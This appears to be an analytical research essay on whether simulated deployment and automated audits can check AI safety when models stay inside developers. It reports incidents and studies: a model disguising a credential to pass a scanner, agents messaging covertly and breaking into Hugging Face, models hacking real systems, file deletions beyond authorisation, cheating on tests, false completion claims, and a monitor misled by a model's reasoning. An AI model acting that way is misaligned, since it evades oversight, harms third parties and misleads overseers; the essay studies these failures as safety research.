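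The refined audits drifted away from their seeds. The drift was worst with GPT-5.5, whose criticism kept the audit's purpose in view only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Drift is a problem when the developer wants to test a particular behaviour. It might help find failures that nobody planned to test for, but the study didn't measure that.

### How much the win rate means

The realism win rate depends heavily on how the judging is done. Critics who showed judges the same pairs in both orders found that the judges favoured the audit more often when it came second. The order changed the win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. When the judges scored transcripts one at a time, every audit scored below every genuine conversation, which implies a win rate of zero. Comparing pairs had given 28% to 45% with Sonnet and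 4% to 7% with Opus.

The critics used only ten audits, all about shutdown or scheming, so their figures don't apply directly to the coding audits. But Kissane and colleagues measured their rise to 32.8% with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. In the critics' small trial of audits built with the same kind of real resources, Opus 4.5 identified the audit in all 50 comparisons. The improvement is probably real, though both the starting figure and the 32.8% might be much lower with a better judge.

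Souly and colleagues report the most encouraging result. They took real coding sessions by staff at AISI, had a model summarise each task, and ran the same tasks through their simulator. The models they tested could barely tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. The most accurate, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Because the tasks were the same, the test measures how realistic the simulated surroundings are, such as the user's messages and the tool outputs. The models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios, often because so much was at stake.

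Better simulation can't remove suspicion that comes from the task itself. Souly and colleagues argue that this may not matter if the task would look just as suspicious in real use. Kissane and colleagues found some support for this, since Sonnet 4.5 also tended to mistake genuine conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests. In a takeoff, however, a model might get used to running a laboratory and stop suspecting a test. Audits done before it was given that role would then have recorded how it behaved while it still suspected tests.

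### How honest research could mislead

A developer also has to decide what to conclude when audits find nothing. The AISI paper *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that AI agents could get this judgement badly wrong without intending to deceive.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a company that uses one generation of agents to study the next. The agents' work goes into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new model is to be scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. If the risk looks low, the company deploys the new model, which then helps assess its successor. Nobody can check the estimate directly, because that would mean giving the model a chance to do serious harm and watching what it did. The company has to rely on indirect evidence, such as audits, and judge how much it is worth. Bowkis and colleagues think people are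 systematically bad at such judgements and so can't reliably train agents to make them.

The agents' mistakes would be hard to see because training rewards work that people approve of, so the remaining errors are the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes no human researcher would think to look for. The paper's example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it.

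Copies of a model would also share their mistakes, so treating their findings as independent is dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a model isn't scheming and rely on the same theory of how models behave. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they reduce the chance to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming model would produce the same results as one that isn't scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 17%, and a thousand more papers relying on that theory would leave it at about that level. Adding more simulated conversations has a similar limit if they are correlated.

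Most sciences recover from mistakes like these because later experiments expose them. Here, what exposes them might be a misaligned model already in use inside the company.

An earlier AISI essay, *Automation collapse*, reaches the related conclusion that people who accept AI-invented safety methods because the test results look good must themselves supply a reason to trust the tests. Even if an agent designed a thousand new audits over a weekend, somebody would still have to explain why passing them is evidence about behaviour in real use.

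The evidence for these worries is mixed. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases, but they acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The saboteur audit is a small example of correct findings adding up to a wrong conclusion, although the agent lost evidence instead of counting it twice. No experiment yet seems to show that AI-written safety research contains more hidden errors than human work.

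The argument about shared blind spots also applies much less to an audit that finds something. If a transcript shows a model telling a cook with $6,000 that his plan is inspired, a person can read it and agree that something is wrong. Shared blind spots are harmful when many audits find no problems, because the auditors may have missed them.

### Testing the replies

One reply is to use models from different developers, which Anthropic already does to some extent. Petri 2.0 used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as auditors, and had Claude, Gemini and GPT models judge every transcript. There is a little evidence that this helps, since Gemini 3 Pro was less inclined than Sonnet 4.5 to mistake harmful but genuine conversations for tests. But *When Synthetic Users Fail* found that different models can share mistakes, and there seems to be no good measurement of how often auditors from different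 companies miss the same failure. In an internal-only takeoff, a developer would also be limited to its rivals' older public models, which might be too weak to audit its newest one.

Changing the audit method may help as much as changing the model that investigates. In AuditBench, Petri's transcripts and ordinary chat worked well for finding different behaviours, even with the same small model investigating. Two methods that each miss a third of failures will together miss far fewer if they miss different ones.

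Human spot checks have better evidence behind them, because Bowman's two hours of reading raised the number of saboteurs caught from one to three. However, he used the judge's scores to choose which transcripts to read, so he could easily have missed a failure that the judge didn't recognise. Random reading can miss failures too. If one transcript in 200 shows sabotage, somebody who reads 100 at random has about a 61% chance of seeing none.

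People can also misread what they check. In one team's study of its own automated research, the researcher in charge had declared a run a success without noticing that an agent had spent part of it gaming the score. The team got a more accurate picture by interrupting the agents and asking what they were trying to do, and some openly described their tricks. This worked because those agents were candid, and it would be much less useful with a model that tried to hide something.

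Another reply is that people will discount research written by AI. A reader of Bowkis and colleagues' paper expects staff to know that some of the work is bad but not which parts, and so to learn only as much from millions of AI-written papers as they would from thousands of human ones. Such discounting is plausible and would prevent much false confidence, but it would also remove much of the benefit of having so much labour. A company racing its rivals may be tempted to discount less than it should.

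Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that would test several of these replies together. One team would have an agent hide errors in a large body of research, and another team would try to find them with AI help. A developer could run a similar test for accidental failures by taking an old model whose surprising faults are now well known, auditing it with agents whose training data ends before anyone described those faults, and counting how many they find.

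## What does each view predict for a takeoff that stays inside developers?

During a takeoff, a developer would want its simulations to give its models practice that makes them more capable, and to show how the models will behave. The simulations might be good enough for both purposes, only one, or neither, so an internal-only takeoff could go in four ways.

| | Simulation is enough to check safety | Simulation is not enough to check safety |
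|---|---|---|
| Simulation is enough to raise capabilities | Progress stays fast, and a later release brings few surprises | Models grow stronger while the developer's knowledge of their behaviour falls behind |
| Simulation is not enough to raise capabilities | Models stall outside coding, but the developer can release them with confidence | Progress slows until developers release their models |

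### Four possible takeoffs

If simulation is enough for both purposes, the optimists are right. A company could build several generations of models between releases, and the public would eventually get one that behaved about as the company had forecast. The company would have less reason to release its models, because it would learn little from doing so.

If simulation is enough for neither, progress outside coding slows until developers release their models, as Reed expects. Companies might then take over industries one at a time and run the businesses themselves to get the data. Reed also thinks that anyone with detailed records of real work, such as European industry, would gain bargaining power, and that policymakers' growing focus on internal deployment may be misplaced. That last conclusion seems to understate the risk. Reed makes an exception for coding, so a company could still make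 a lot of progress in AI research and hacking before the slowdown began. Lermen points out that dangerous abilities are often closely related to the ones developers want, and that Mythos Preview is strong at both attacking and defending computer systems.

The most worrying case is that simulation raises capabilities but can't check safety. Lermen expects automation to favour capability research because progress there is easy to score. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the strongest publicly reported model scored about 20% when the test came out in 2024, and several passed 85% by early 2026. Researchers have no comparable score for whether a model avoids deceiving people or seeking power. Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers also can't safely let a model try to do serious harm to find out whether it would.

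If capability grows at Lermen's rate k and the developer's ability to test its models grows at a slower rate s, the ratio of capability to testing ability grows as e^((k−s)t). If capability doubled every four months and testing ability every eight (invented numbers), then after a year capability would be 8 times its starting level and testing ability 2.8 times, so the ratio would have nearly tripled. Inside the company this would look much like success, because benchmark scores would rise and audits would find little. The developer might not discover that its testing had fallen behind until other people started using the model.

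In the remaining case, simulation can check safety but can't raise capabilities. This is possible because a grader that can spot reckless advice about a food truck may not help teach a model to run one. The company would then need customers to improve its models and would have little reason to fear releasing them.

The answer could also differ by type of work. A company might be able to simulate nearly everything it needs for coding but very little of what it needs for negotiating a lease.

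### What to look for after a release

A release is the best test of these views, provided the developer seals its forecasts beforehand. If synthetic deployment is adequate:

- Forecasts of failure rates should be about as accurate after six months of internal use as after six weeks.
- Nearly all the serious failures that users report should already be on the developer's sealed list.
- Forecasts should do about as well for personal advice as for coding.
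- When a forecast is wrong, the developer should usually be able to find the cause in its own software and fix it without new data from people.

If the critics are right:

- Errors should grow with the number of months since the developer last had fresh public data.
- They should also grow with the size of the capability jump, even after a short delay.
- They should be worst where people use the model in open-ended ways, such as asking for advice or handing over a whole project, and smaller in coding.
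- Models that did very well in simulated versions of unfamiliar jobs should disappoint real customers, then improve once the developer can learn from those customers.

A developer could test the predictions about time and capability with a simple model. Let E be the size of a forecast error in doublings, so that a forecast off by a factor of two has E = 1 and one off by a factor of four has E = 2. Then

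E = a + bm + cJ,

where m is the number of months since the last fresh public data, J is the number of times capability has doubled since then, and a is the error that remains even with fresh data. Adequacy predicts that b and c are close to zero. The critics predict that at least one of them is clearly positive, and larger for open-ended use.

For ordinary chat, Williams and colleagues' replays suggest that both are small, since using chats two or three years old added only about half a doubling to the average error. The error grew much more for forecasts of failures in agents' work.

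Separating b from c would be hard during a takeoff. Under Lermen's equation, J = km/ln 2, so months and doublings rise together, and a company progressing at a steady pace couldn't tell which of them caused its errors. Comparing companies that progress at different speeds might help. The difference matters for Patel's proposal of 90 days of public use, because that rule is based on time. If errors depend mostly on capability, a rule based on doublings would make more sense.

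Each release also provides only one value of m and one of J, however many kinds of failure the developer tracks. A company that went a year without a release would have no new values to fit the model to, just when it most needed to know whether its forecasts still worked.

### Staff and agents are users too

The newest model would still have real users in an internal-only takeoff, because the company's staff would use it for their work. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), describes staff using the model for research, model training and security, sometimes with little human involvement. Anthropic treats data from this use as its main protection against evaluation awareness, since the work is genuine. It concedes that internal use is less diverse and less adversarial than other tests, and so may not show behaviour that emerges only in strange or extreme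 situations.

Internal use can be very large. According to AINews, OpenAI has reviewed tens of millions of its employees' coding-agent sessions, using a model that reads the full record of each session, including the agent's reasoning. If 30 million sessions contained no example of some failure, and the monitor could be trusted to spot it, OpenAI could rule out a rate above one in ten million for that kind of work, but it would have learned almost nothing about how the model talks to people doing other kinds of work, such as line cooks.

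Staff use covers the failures that come up in research and engineering, such as cheating on tests, exceeding instructions, escaping a sandbox and claiming to have finished a job. For example, when a scanner blocked OpenAI's long-running model from using an access credential, the model disguised the credential to get it through, and openly explained what it was doing. Each step could look acceptable alone, so OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause the session. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long sessions, and trained the new model to do better. Several weeks after restoring access to the model, OpenAI had seen no further serious circumvention.

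OpenAI says the tests it built from these incidents made the model safer in real use. Simulation was useful here, but OpenAI learned what to simulate from the real incidents.

The failures that show up in staff use may be the most important ones to observe during a takeoff, because the model's main job would be AI research. But developers would learn much less from it about emotional dependence, advice to people in a crisis, fraud, or children who lie about their age. Employees also understand the models unusually well and may forgive mistakes that would hurt somebody else.

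As agents take over more of the work, most users inside the company would be AI agents, which might not report problems. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would write about a trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 full-time readers could read. Internal use would produce plenty of real observations, but the developer would depend on AI monitors to notice the important ones.

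### What public use would miss as well

Some failures might stay hidden even with a billion users. A scheming model would have a reason to behave well whenever it couldn't succeed at serious harm, and a user asking for savings advice gives it no chance to. It might get that chance when it runs a laboratory's security or trains its successor.

Anthropic accepts that a model could, in principle, go unnoticed "over many months even after public deployment" because it had decided not to risk getting caught. The company thinks this is very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, partly because they are bad at keeping secrets. In one test, an investigator agent tried to extract a password that models were told never to reveal, and no recent model could reliably protect it through a long conversation.

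Anthropic also argues that its assessment would probably have caught Mythos Preview if the model had consistently pursued bad goals. In a discussion of the risk report, the safety research organisation Redwood Research suggests that such assessments aren't yet critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. That reassurance would weaken with each new generation of models during a takeoff.

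Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is scheming. If a scheming model would certainly behave well in public, 90 days of trouble-free public use would leave that figure at 5%. If a scheming model had a 50% chance of slipping up in that time, the figure would fall to about 2.6%. Trouble-free public use is therefore weaker evidence against scheming when a scheming model would be more careful, and a stronger model would probably be more careful.

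This makes it easier for synthetic deployment to match public deployment on the most serious failures, but it also makes matching it less reassuring. Simulation even has an advantage, because a developer can stage an opportunity for serious harm and watch what the model does. The test works only if the model believes the opportunity is real, so evaluation awareness matters more here than the accuracy of simulated users.

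Public use would still help find failures that only particular inputs trigger, because millions of users would try far more kinds of input than a company's staff. Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which a model has similar bad goals in most situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears in narrow circumstances. It thinks audits are better at finding the coherent kind, because many different inputs could expose it, and relies more on internal use and monitoring to find the context-dependent kind.

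A model might also scheme clumsily before it learned to scheme carefully, and users could notice its mistakes. Anthropic expects some of these failures to give warning. In a fast takeoff, however, the clumsy stage could begin and end between two releases, when only the developer's staff and monitors could detect it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the deleted files

A few events in 2026 roughly test these predictions. The release of GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to a proper test, because OpenAI had described a failure in advance and users then reported something similar.

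The warning came from OpenAI's replay of its employees' coding tasks. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* describes a case in which a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking. It later acknowledged that it might have destroyed unsaved work.

In July, eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* described complaints from three developers who said Sol had deleted local files or live data. One said the trouble began when the model had finished its task and started cleaning up. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who said the company had looked into a handful of reports and that most of the deletions happened when people gave the coding agent full access to their computers and ran it without a sandbox or automatic review. He said the model would try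 to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that tells programs where a user's personal files are, then delete those files by mistake.

This supports the optimists, since OpenAI forecast the right kind of failure without any public users of the new model. But the critics also expect forecasts to do best in coding, and this forecast came from replaying real employees' work, not from invented users. Users also revealed the particular combination of settings and mistakes that caused most of the deletions, which the published forecast lacked. A handful of reports can't show whether OpenAI had the rate right. The forecast didn't prevent the damage either, because OpenAI released the model anyway.

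### Mythos Preview's weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for weeks before announcing it, so the model should be a good test of what a long internal period can reveal. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting the model work more widely as an agent inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

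During testing and early use by staff and a few outside partners, Anthropic saw versions of the model take reckless measures to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, apparently try to cover them up. All severe incidents of this kind involved early versions, before Anthropic made some of its most effective training changes. Internal use can therefore expose serious failures and give a developer time to fix them.

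Anthropic gave only selected customers access to Mythos Preview, so we can't tell from this case whether Anthropic's forecasts would have held up with the public. Anthropic partly agrees with the critics about the size of the capability jump. Its earlier models had shown no sign of dangerous hidden goals after release, which is some reason to trust the next one, but Anthropic gave this argument less weight than usual because Mythos Preview was a bigger step up from its predecessor than previous models had been.

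Later disclosures support the optimists on one point and undermine them on another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company undid three days of Mythos Preview's training in February after noticing that the model was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to score well for honesty. In April it paused changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems, including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. It found these problems without public users.

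But the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. People had to decide what to do about each flagged environment, and they sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. More AI labour would probably help, but only if it could both find the problems and decide what to do about them. Otherwise it would give the same people more warnings to judge.

### Seen in May, understood in July

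A developer can also have evidence of a failure without understanding it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened with a research model that the company never intended to release. In May, during training, agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service. Later that month, an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access.

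In early July the agents' activity broke the service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, but the people leading the response didn't know what the messages meant. The agents soon found another way to communicate. During a test of their hacking ability, they worked together to break into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, almost ten weeks after the first message.

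Public use couldn't have given any warning, because the public never had the model. It also seems unlikely that ordinary users would have created the conditions that led to the break-in. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI models had tried and never solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents kept trying to solve problems that may have had no solution.

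Optimists can point out that the evidence was in OpenAI's records and that enough AI labour might have read it in time. When OpenAI searched the records afterwards, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on. But it used monitors it had improved using what it learned from the incident. Even many agents reading transcripts in May might have missed the evidence if nobody had told them it mattered.

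Outsiders then found that the activity had reached more websites, Fortune (2026) reported, including a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, which recorded agents requesting a single news page tens of thousands of times. Outside researchers also revealed a separate case in which OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. OpenAI had considered it similar to cases it had already disclosed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. So people outside a company can sometimes learn about an internal-only model from the traces it leaves on their systems. These traces are a poor substitute for user reports, because they appear only after the model has escaped its restrictions.

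The published cases are also a selected sample. OpenAI said it would write a framework for reporting misalignment, but Tyler Johnston of the watchdog Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 incidents in which an agent both exceeded its task and deceived somebody. No agent on the list effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that did either would be much less likely to get onto the list, so the list can't show that this never happens.

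### Models that were told the internet wasn't real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that amount to an accidental experiment on simulation. Each happened during a test of Claude's hacking ability built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected, and Claude broke into real systems.

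Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was on a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript.

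Anthropic's first account, in July, said the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion. When researchers edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

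This case is fair evidence for the critics' claim that developers fail to test for situations they haven't imagined. Anthropic's audits before release had given no sign of misalignment this severe, and the company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. However, the failure was an extreme version of behaviour that Anthropic had already described in earlier models. Public deployment probably wouldn't have revealed it either, because released models have safeguards that were absent from the tests. Anthropic found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

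Simulation became much more useful once Anthropic knew what to look for. Anthropic recreated the situation with an automated auditor, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The figure was 39% for the earlier Opus 4.8 and, among newer models, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Because the rate jumped and then fell, a developer can't assume that behaviour changes smoothly as capability grows, or that a forecast that worked for the last model will work for the next.

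These percentages don't measure how often the failure would happen in real use, because the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often the necessary conditions arise outside its tests. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three of the four incidents.

The results are also hard to interpret because the models in the new tests were in fact in a simulation. In every run with severe harm, the model wrote that something about the situation was fake. The belief that nothing was real seems to have made harmful actions more likely, whereas developers usually worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. A simulation could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Genuine use is also less immune to this problem than Anthropic's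 risk report suggests, since Mythos 5 was connected to the real internet and still wrote that it was in a simulation.

The incidents also exposed a weakness in using AI to read transcripts. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, based on Opus 4.8, over the record of Mythos 5's attack. When the record included Mythos 5's reasoning, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it also accepted the claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.
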